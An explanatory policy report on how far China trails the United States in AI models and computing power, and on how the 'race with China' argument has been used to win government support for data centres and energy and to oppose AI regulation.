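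On December 8, no Chinese model ranked in the top ten on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The best one, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been only 4 points, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

Part of the change came from the test itself. Artificial Analysis now gives 60% of the weight to private questions and 55% to complex tasks that a model must carry out as an agent (the categories overlap). Developers can't train a model on private questions, so high scores are less likely to come from familiarity with the test. The new version exposed weaknesses of Chinese models in scientific research and software engineering. New American models account for much of the rest of the change. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by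 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

Small percentage gaps can also be misleading. If two models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores will be close even if one is far better at harder work.

Even reports on the same index can seem to conflict. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the Chinese company Moonshot's model 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Huxiu reported a much larger gap, 18 points, for what was supposedly China's best model. Both could be right if EconoTimes compared Kimi with American models that rank below Claude Fable 5.2, or used earlier scores.

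Other estimates measure the gap in time. EconoTimes reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match one American model on a different index. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimated that American labs led by six to nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also put the possible gap at up to nine months.

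The best supported estimates put China roughly three to nine months behind the United States. The low figures tend to come from matching one model on one set of tests, which is easier than matching American labs at everything. Public tests also miss any stronger model that a company has not released.

A six-month lead may become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1%. If such help brings each new model sooner, the leader could make more progress in those six months than the follower does. But a follower with a good enough model would get some of the same help, and how much it could use would depend on its computing power.

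### The gap in computing power

In January 2026, when the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was only 4 points, Chinese technology leaders were already playing down the prospect of soon overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). They were cautious partly because they were short of computing power.

One of the most detailed estimates of that shortage concerns Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, among the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity for the research group Epoch AI, starting with satellite photographs. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can use. They excluded one of Horinger's three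 zones because it had too little cooling for AI chips. The other two contained four apparently complete buildings with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of these seemed to be running. In some photographs, for example, moving fans had left coloured traces.

The researchers then estimated which chips were inside. Using figures for Huawei's sales, and assuming that chips enter use four months after they are sold, they estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910Bs. A 910C performs about three quarters as well as Nvidia's H100, so the whole site was equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

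This figure is uncertain. The researchers' 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to about 104,000 H100s in December 2026, when its next building should open, and will not reach 141,000 until another opens in early 2028. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed this one.

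Comparing single sites is an imperfect way to compare countries, because one country may spread its chips across more sites. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the two chipmakers by multiplying the performance of each company's chips by the number it produces. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) compares the two countries and their leading labs, and Wang also gave a ratio for the two countries.

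| What is compared | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| Total computing power of the chips that Nvidia and Huawei produce | About 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |
| All AI computing power in each country | 7 to 1 or 9 to 1 | Freedom Frequency; Parrack |
| One leading lab in each country | About 3.5 to 1 | Parrack |

These ratios are compatible because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips they have bought, rented abroad or smuggled, so China is less far behind than Huawei is. The gap between individual labs is even smaller, presumably because more large companies share the American total.

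The national ratio also limits what China could gain by pooling its chips. At 9 to 1, any American lab with more than a ninth of the country's computing power has more than all of China. If Beijing took every AI chip from Alibaba, Tencent and other companies and devoted them all to a single project, that project might only match the largest American labs. It would be in a much stronger position than any Chinese lab is today, but it would take computing power away from the factories and services that the AI+ Initiative is meant to help.

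Research speeds up less than proportionally with computing power, partly because researchers must wait for the results of some experiments before they can design others. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the computing power might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. The American advantage in research speed may therefore be much smaller than its advantage in computing power. But once AI is built, a country with nine times the computing power can run about nine times as many copies of a similar model.

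American companies are also spending far more than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, while Alibaba's three-year plan averages about $18 billion a year. Comparing four companies with one exaggerates the difference, but Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times Alibaba's yearly average.

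China's best hope of closing the gap is to make better chips and more of them. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, because export controls restrict what it most needs to grow. Some Chinese companies say they can already manage with domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. If the claim is true, and each chip was as fast as a 910C, Meituan had the equivalent of about 38,000 H100s, or roughly a thirtieth of Colossus 2's computing power. Chinese companies could then train large models without Nvidia, but on a much smaller scale than the biggest American projects.

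Even Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls, describes the American position as one of "great strength". It thinks the main task is to avoid squandering this advantage. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, China catches up with the help of American computing power.

### Copying and open models

A company can also narrow the gap through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy the methods behind them, because China could then close much of the gap overnight.

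Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model at once, while a company that distils a model learns only what its answers reveal, and usually has to wait until the model is on sale. Distillation can therefore keep a follower close behind, but it is a poor way to take the lead. Because of distillation, a Chinese model's score may also overstate how well its developer would do without American models to learn from.

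Ahmed and Huxiu both list a crackdown on distillation among the current troubles of Chinese labs. The gap has widened, as one would expect after the crackdown if those labs had relied heavily on copying. But the new scoring, the chip shortage and the run of American releases could also explain the change, so it proves little about how much the labs copied.

American labs mostly keep their model weights secret, while Chinese labs publish many of theirs. This counts against the idea of a state-led race to superintelligence, since a government that expected one model to decide the future of the world would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best models. This evidence is limited because a company that is behind can publish its models to gain users, then stop once it is ahead.

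Open models matter more in the contest over how widely each country's AI is used. An American start-up can download a Chinese model, adapt it and run it on its own computers without paying the developer. If it did so, that would suggest the model is good and cheap enough for its business, and American labs would lose a customer.

Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models, but their price advantage is no longer certain. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla found Chinese open-weight models drastically cheaper to use. But Huxiu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 15 points higher and cost $1.01. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it uses many more words to finish a task.

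### What would reveal a state-led race?

There is strong evidence that Chinese companies compete hard, that some of them want to build AGI, and that American labs are ahead, by months in their models and by a larger margin in computing power. Whether the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first has to be inferred. Its plans, its chip policy and the absence of a central project suggest that it is not. The opposite view currently has less support, because most of the facts its supporters cite would also be expected if Beijing simply wanted a strong AI industry.

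Better intelligence could change that. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which warns that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress, proposes following the electricity use of data centres, the smuggling of chips, and the most important organisations and researchers. Any single sign could have an ordinary explanation, but several of these together would make a state-led race much more likely:

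- Beijing moves chips from competing companies into one project, or orders those companies to train a model together.
- Satellite images or grid data reveal a data centre on the scale of Colossus 2 that no company admits to owning.
- Leading researchers from several labs stop publishing at about the same time, or Beijing replaces its advice against foreign travel with a ban.
- Chinese labs stop releasing the weights of their best models, even though doing so still wins them users.
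- The government drops its objections to Nvidia chips and buys as many as it can, at the expense of Huawei.
- An official plan gives AGI a deadline, a budget and a single body in charge.

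## How has the argument won government support for data centres, energy and military AI?

American officials backed the AI industry without waiting for signs like these. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and companies, research groups and campaigners replied by mid-March, according to Just Security. OpenAI's reply, the plan and the orders that came with it are all public, so anyone can compare the company's requests with what the government did.

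A match between a request and a government measure doesn't prove that fear of China persuaded anyone. Officials may have already wanted the measure, or liked it because it created jobs. It helps to ask whether a claim about China supports one request more than another, and whether officials would have decided differently without that claim.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's reply came from Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. He cited DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, although he rated R1 as no better than several American models. These were his main requests:

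| Request | Claim about China | How well the claim fits the request |
|---|---|---|
| Protect companies that join a voluntary federal partnership from state rules on the security of advanced models | State laws burden American developers but are hard to enforce against Chinese ones | Fits, but would fit almost any American rule equally well |
| Keep the three tiers of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, but admit more countries to the top one | Other countries may build on Chinese AI instead | Fits closely, since the request concerns who supplies whom |
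| Protect the use of copyrighted works in training | Chinese developers will use the works whatever the law says | Fits, if those works matter as much as he assumes |
| Tax credits, loans, guarantees and government purchases of computing power | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by the Communist Party | Loose; would fit a subsidy for any industry in which China invests |
| Faster permits, more power lines, and priority for data centres in buying turbines and transformers | China can marshal energy and money quickly | Fits the need for speed, but not the choice of data centres over other users |
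| Faster approval and purchase of AI by federal agencies | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military | Fits the armed forces much better than other agencies |

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and wrote that OpenAI invoked it in every policy proposal. OpenAI did invoke China in all five chapters, but not for every proposal in them. For example, Lehane did not cite China as a reason to let families use college savings plans to train electricians.

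His boldest claim was that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use (the copyright doctrine that allows some copying without permission), "the race for AI is effectively over". This assumes that courts would rule against the companies, that licences would cost too much, and that the missing works would matter more than America's large advantage in computing power. Losing fair use would certainly raise costs, but companies could still train on books they paid for, and a government worried about China could help pay for the licences.

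The rivalry with China also doesn't clearly justify the request for public money. Lehane wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were already available to invest in AI infrastructure. If so, it isn't obvious why taxpayers should add more. He answered that newcomers need help to compete with the established cloud companies, which is an argument about competition between American firms.

His case for faster government purchasing is stronger. He wrote that federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, and that there was no clear evidence the longer process protected data better. If he is right, the government should shorten the process regardless of China, but if the longer process does protect data, the risk of Chinese spying is a reason to keep it. One of his suggested criteria for faster approval was that a model rank in the top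 20 on a recognized test, which would have suited OpenAI well.

### The "electron gap"

In October 2025, OpenAI followed up with a letter, mainly about electricity, to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In it, Lehane (2025) wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), which had introduced the phrase "electron gap" a month earlier, estimates that one gigawatt can power a small American city. Lehane wanted a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, about twice what the country added in 2024.

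To reach it, he asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. He also asked for grants and loans for manufacturers, a national stockpile of materials such as copper and rare earths, and faster environmental permits. Another proposal, "Classified Stargate", would use private capital to build secure data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. It was named after Stargate, OpenAI's own building programme, which then had plans for nearly 7 GW of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Even a 10% credit on that sum would be worth $40 billion.

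China added far more generating capacity than America, but it is unclear what one of Lehane's percentages measures. He wrote that China's additions made up more than half of "all global electricity growth" and that America contributed 51 GW, "or 12%". If 51 GW were 12% of the world's new capacity, the world would have added 425 GW, less than China alone. The 12% either compares America's additions with China's or is a share of something else, such as growth in electricity use.

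Capacity also measures the most a power station can produce at one moment, and solar panels produce nothing at night. China set a record for new wind and solar capacity in 2024, so its 429 GW will yield much less electricity than 429 GW of nuclear plants would. Most of that electricity will run factories, homes and trains.

China's AI developers mainly lack chips. The shortage of electricity matters more to the United States, because American companies can buy more chips than they may be able to power. That would be a problem even if China had built no power stations. China's spare capacity makes it worse only if Chinese companies get enough chips, because they could then start using them sooner. The electron gap is therefore also an argument for export controls, though Lehane used it mainly to ask for help with building.

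OpenAI has also used the 429 GW figure in a submission about science, to argue that universities and national laboratories need more computing power. The same figure supports a copper stockpile, a tax credit and a university computing programme, so officials cannot use it to decide which to fund first.

The requests for money drew criticism in Congress. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested the government could "backstop" the company's investments in data centres, then said the word had "muddied the point". In response, a letter to Sacks and Kratsios on the Senate Banking Committee's website said OpenAI had directly asked the administration for tax credits and loans.

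### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) makes the most detailed case for government help. Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. It estimated that training one leading model would take a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. A handful of companies training at that scale would together need 20 to 25 GW, and running the finished models would take about as much again.

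The 50 GW is a forecast of what American companies will want, and China is not part of that calculation. Such forecasts change quickly. In 2023 one leading estimate was that AI data centres worldwide would need 14 to 19 GW in 2028. By 2025 RAND's estimate for the same year was 117 GW. Anthropic's own target had been 50 additional gigawatts by 2027, according to a summary of its March proposals, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*. If a power line is built for demand that never arrives, the money is wasted, and the local utility's household customers could be the ones who paid. Anthropic wanted the government to make developers pay for the lines built for them.

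The delays it described are real obstacles for anyone who wants to build:

- Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years.
- New power lines have taken more than ten years to complete on average since 2005, largely because each state on the route must approve them.
- Builders completed only 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with about 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s.
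- American manufacturers can take about three years to deliver a transformer or a circuit breaker.

A large data centre takes up to two years to build, so one due to open in 2028 needs its approvals by 2026. China typically issues construction permits in three to six months. Anthropic warned against copying the Chinese system, in which many officials skirt environmental reviews, but thought the comparison showed why America had to hurry.

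Governments have good reason to help expand the power grid even without a foreign rival. A state has little reason to approve a power line that crosses its land to serve customers elsewhere, and no single company can solve that problem. Makers of electrical transformers hesitate to expand because they fear that demand from AI might fade. A federal loan guarantee would get the factories built, but it would shift the risk from the manufacturer to the taxpayer. The same reasons apply to power for steelworks or housing, so they support a better grid for everyone more clearly than they support giving AI projects priority.

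Anthropic ties energy to national security by arguing that developers who can't find power at home may build abroad, where adversaries could more easily steal their technology. It repeated the point in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. This argument is more precise than the electron gap, and it depends on where the data centres would go and how well they would be guarded. Companies can also use it to bargain with the government. The AI Now Institute says OpenAI threatened to move its business if the government did not support it enough.

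### What the government did

Federal support for AI infrastructure began before Trump returned to office. Biden's officials met the large cloud companies in September 2024 and set up a task force on data centres. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025), from Biden's last month in office, recommended faster permits that would still protect "our other interests". According to the AI Now Institute, this support came with a few conditions, such as using renewable energy and meeting security standards, which Trump rolled back.

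In July, the Trump White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", which committed the country to building AI infrastructure under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" The plan cited China's growing grid as a reason to build more power stations, and proposed faster permits, federal land for data centres and a ban on closing important power plants too early. It also called for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively".

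On July 23 Trump put much of this into effect with an executive order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). He told the Commerce Department to start a programme of financial support but set no budget for it. The support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy what a project produces. He also told the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites to developers, and the Pentagon to lease out land on military bases.

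The order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, power lines and chip factories that serve them. A project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. Every data centre covered by the order therefore qualifies by its size, and its owner doesn't have to show that it makes the country safer.

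Trump also changed when federal money triggers an environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study the effects of major projects they carry out, fund or approve. The order requires agencies to presume that they lack substantial control over a project if they pay less than half its cost, so the money alone does not trigger a review. A $2 billion data centre could receive almost $1 billion under this rule.

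The Permitting Council, a federal office that coordinates agencies' reviews, also took on data centres. In June 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Permitting Boss Aims to Deliver on AI Data Center Plans* (2025) named OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's $100 billion of American factories as examples of what Trump wanted built. By February 2026, the council was listing a power plant, its transmission line and the data centre they serve as one project, so they no longer went through separate reviews. Its director said this cut the time needed by 25%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* (2026). The first project she named for this approach was a data centre in California with geothermal power.

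The House also backed a bill to speed up permit reviews in December 2025, as Associated Press' *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews for new energy and infrastructure* (2025) reported. Lehane's October letter had endorsed one such proposal, the SPEED Act.

The government also enlisted its own laboratories. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, cites "a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The energy secretary is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and other resources into one platform and apply it in six fields, including nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, according to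 Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*. The race explains the programme's urgency better than its aims, because better reactors and materials would be worth having even if China did no research.

### The Pentagon as a customer

Military support for AI goes back further. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defense secretary, warned of China's ambitions and called on technology companies to work with the armed forces. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The increase was well short of the fivefold rise that Schmidt's commission had recommended.

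Two of the companies that had pressed for more spending also won large contracts. Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. An "up to" figure is usually a limit on what the government may order, not a payment. Palantir's limit is more than five times the Pentagon's entire AI request for 2024, so the money must be spread over several years or come partly from other budgets.

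The claim about China is more relevant to military AI than to any other part of the programme, because an army's needs depend on whom it may have to fight, and China is the United States' most capable military rival. If Chinese forces can process satellite images in minutes, American forces that take hours are in danger. The White House therefore told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare American use of AI regularly with that of rivals. It also wanted agreements that would give the military priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

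But a military need for AI does not show which company should supply it or at what price. Lehane wrote that the government had too few AI chips in its classified systems and proposed that OpenAI help to fill the gap. He may well be right about the shortage, but an official deciding whether to accept would still want an independent estimate of its size and a competing offer.

### What a security label lets a project skip

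Both companies wanted to use national security to get around ordinary rules. Lehane suggested a "national security waiver" from NEPA. Anthropic proposed security exemptions broader than the existing exception for emergencies, citing similar exemptions in clean air and endangered species laws. It also recommended building on federal land, partly because this avoids state and local zoning, which is where neighbours most often get to object.

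The objection to the label is that it replaces the usual questions about what a project costs, who benefits and whether something cheaper would do. Lehane wanted the government to get turbines and transformers to data centres by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it make suppliers fill certain orders first. If a factory has a three-year waiting list, moving a data centre to the front makes a hospital or a housing estate wait longer. That delay may be justified for a data centre that serves the armed forces, but it is much harder to justify for one that mostly runs AI shopping assistants.

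Anthropic would use the act only as a last resort, to get grid connections for data centres that train the most advanced models. But Trump's order applies equally to training models and running them.

Supporters can reply that environmental review was never a good way to judge whether a project's benefits outweigh its harms. NEPA requires agencies to study and disclose a project's effects, but not to choose the option that does the most good, and years of delay also do harm. The order's new exemptions are supposed to cover only activities that normally have no significant effect on the environment. On this view, the government is only removing paperwork, and the real test of a data centre's worth is whether investors will pay for it.

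That reply works for projects that use only private money. It is weaker once the government adds loans, guarantees and tax credits, because investors who can pass their losses to taxpayers will approve projects they would otherwise reject. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* leaves the choice to Congress, which could treat power for data centres as "a distinctive national priority" with its own permit rules, or keep current law and watch how the industry develops.

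### Did the claim about China change any decisions?

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that you could get anything done by attaching the word China to it. OpenAI's March requests are a small test of this claim, because Lehane tied all of them to China and they had very different results.

The requests for faster permits, federal help with finance and quicker security approvals largely succeeded, and by October Lehane was praising the administration's progress on the approvals. The White House at first only partly met the request on state laws, telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. The Action Plan has no section on copyright, although Lehane had warned that the race could be lost over it. Within two months of his letter, the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule,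 which he had wanted to keep and amend.

Most of the successful requests were for things the administration already wanted. Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, seven weeks before OpenAI wrote. Lehane described several of the financial measures as "solutions already proposed by this Administration". The China argument may have made these policies easier to defend, but the documents do not show that it caused them, and the order on data centres never mentions China.

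The White House's older dislike of what it calls "radical climate dogma" explains its choice of energy sources better than the race with China does. China opened the electron gap partly by building wind and solar power at record speed, and an administration that cared above all about closing it would presumably use every source available. Trump's order lists equipment for gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, which can run steadily on demand, but not for wind or solar. The omission has an engineering reason, since data centres run day and night. But Anthropic thought that solar power, batteries and geothermal energy might be the cheapest choices over the next few years, and warned that favouring some sources over others could make American AI less competitive.

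Phenomenal World points to a similar mismatch in chip policy, where the White House let H20 sales to China resume in the same month it published its plan to win the race.

Fear of China did shape some of the details. The White House wanted data centres, and the power and telecoms networks that support them, to contain no technology from foreign adversaries. It also told a federal testing centre to check Chinese models for censorship and party propaganda. The equipment rule could slow construction because American grid components have long waiting times, but officials were willing to accept some delay to keep Chinese technology out.

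## How is the argument used against AI regulation, and would rules cost the United States its lead?

The White House has had little patience with delays caused by safety and consumer protection rules. Many companies and politicians oppose such rules, arguing that China would overtake a country that held back its own developers. This argument holds only if the rules would slow American developers enough to shrink their lead. That may be true of some rules but not others, because having to publish a safety plan affects a developer's schedule very differently from having to wait for a licence.

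### Privacy, antitrust and SB 1047

Zuckerberg brought up China at his 2018 Senate hearing on privacy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that his notes also included a warning, in case antitrust came up, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 the CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Apple, warned that antitrust bills in the House would undermine American technological leadership.

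*Regulate or Compete?*, an essay from the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, collects examples of this argument, including Eric Schmidt's advice to wait "until something bad happens" before regulating AI. "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation," he said. But Beijing's overhaul of its technology industry in 2021 cut the value of Chinese companies by about $1 trillion. Opponents of US House bills aimed at the largest technology platforms also cited competition with China, among many other objections, and the bills lapsed at the end of 2022.

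A major fight followed in California in 2024 over SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of advanced models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

Many opponents warned that companies and engineers would leave California. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made a national version of this argument in a letter to Wiener. He wrote that the federal government, not the states, should set the rules because advanced AI affected national security and American competitiveness. Anthropic, which also wants America to stay ahead of China, concluded after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

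California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

### The moratorium that the Senate rejected

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters relied heavily on the argument that the United States had to compete with China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the head of a technology trade group who called the moratorium "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". When Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee,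 announced a hearing that month, he said that America should beat China by out-innovating it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

Leading Democrats agreed that the United States was in a race with China but opposed the moratorium. At Cruz's hearing Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Less than two months later she helped Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, defeat the measure, which Cruz had softened into a condition on federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. That count overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed.

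By November, Republicans were again seeking support for language to block state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt failed too.

### An executive order and a year of bargaining

On December 11, 2025, Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he declared that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, its AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He did not name China. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States with laws on that list were to lose some federal broadband money.

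Trump complained that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate beyond the state's borders. Only the first complaint is mainly about speed, since a law could do either of the other two things without delaying American AI. He also told his advisers to spare state child-safety rules when they drafted a federal law, although those rules can slow a product as much as any others.

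The advisers' proposals came out on March 20, 2026. They asked Congress for preemption, which means overriding or blocking state laws with a federal one. Reed Smith, a law firm, quotes the targets as laws that "impose undue burdens" or undermine the strategy for "global AI dominance". States would have had to stay out of three areas:

- the development of AI
- uses of AI for anything that would be legal without it
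- developers' liability for what other people do with their models

CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that these categories are broad and that the risks of the most advanced models got little attention. Two days earlier, Blackburn had published a rival draft that would override state laws only where they conflicted with its own protections, and would impose a duty of care on AI developers.

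Later proposals offered opponents more in return for preemption. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. Within a week, the White House was offering to trade preemption for online safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026). Meanwhile, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*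 (2026).

By September Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a much stronger federal law. Stan (2026) relayed the terms from Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would override state laws, but it would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

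Cruz still made the race argument, saying he would "rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots" (Phillips, 2026, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*). But he was willing to discuss a power that goes well beyond anything in SB 53.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is possible.

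### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind these campaigns, which is that a country should drop or postpone oversight until it has an unbeatable lead because each month gained does more for its security than the oversight would. He argues that when every country reasons this way, all of them end up less safe.

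Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems but questions whether deregulation solves them. He finds three promises in the Regulation Sacrifice, all of which he thinks are false: that the US lead will last, that dropping rules will speed up innovation, and that the country will be safer as a result.

Abiri argues that a lead would not last, because Chinese models have caught up quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the answers of competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though America had about ten times as much computing power. Falling costs, published research, leaks and researchers who change jobs all help followers catch up. Arbel and Tokson add that DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI's o1 showed, in September 2024, that extra computation at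 the time of answering could make a model much better at reasoning. Abiri concludes that a country that gives up oversight accepts lasting risks for a temporary advantage.

The gap has since widened again on some tests, and people who share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence would want to protect even a short lead. Abiri's evidence is a stronger argument against people who expect decades of ordinary competition.

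On innovation, he replies that good regulation often helps companies. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut authorisation time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM reported that common standards for tracking the origin of data more than halved the time it spent clearing data for use.

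Most of this evidence shows that well-run regulation is faster than badly run regulation, not that it is faster than no regulation. Without a regulator, a drug company would not have to wait the 9.9 months. IBM was describing its own programme, and the investor survey that Abiri offers as early evidence about AI was about digital assets. He also concedes that bad rules do harm. After the Dodd-Frank Act tightened American banking rules, 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. His examples refute the claim that regulation always slows innovation, but they don't show how much a particular AI rule would slow it.

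Abiri argues that deregulation removes a country's own defenses. Foreign propaganda is harder to spread on platforms that must label synthetic media and face liability for ignoring it. He wants safeguards such as screening DNA orders because AI may help small groups make biological weapons within a few years. He also warns that countries in a hurry might later deploy AGI they cannot control.

An advocate of rapid development can object that rules for American developers won't keep AI tools from a hostile government, which may use a model from anywhere. That is a fair objection to rules on models, but it doesn't apply to rules on social media platforms or DNA suppliers, which work no matter who built the model. Those rules also add almost nothing to the cost of training a model, so they have little effect on the American lead.

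### What safety testing costs in days

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that the race is real and estimates how safety rules would affect the US lead. He considers SB 53 and a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act. Both apply mainly to the largest developers, who must publish safety policies, refrain from punishing whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any models that could.

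Alexander starts from a 10-to-1 American advantage in computing power, which he thinks amounts to a lead of one to two years. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests on what he estimates are annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, so he allows $25 million for a large company. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that. AI lab employees told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to nearer 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for what safety campaigners may ask for next, such as outside audits. America could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times.

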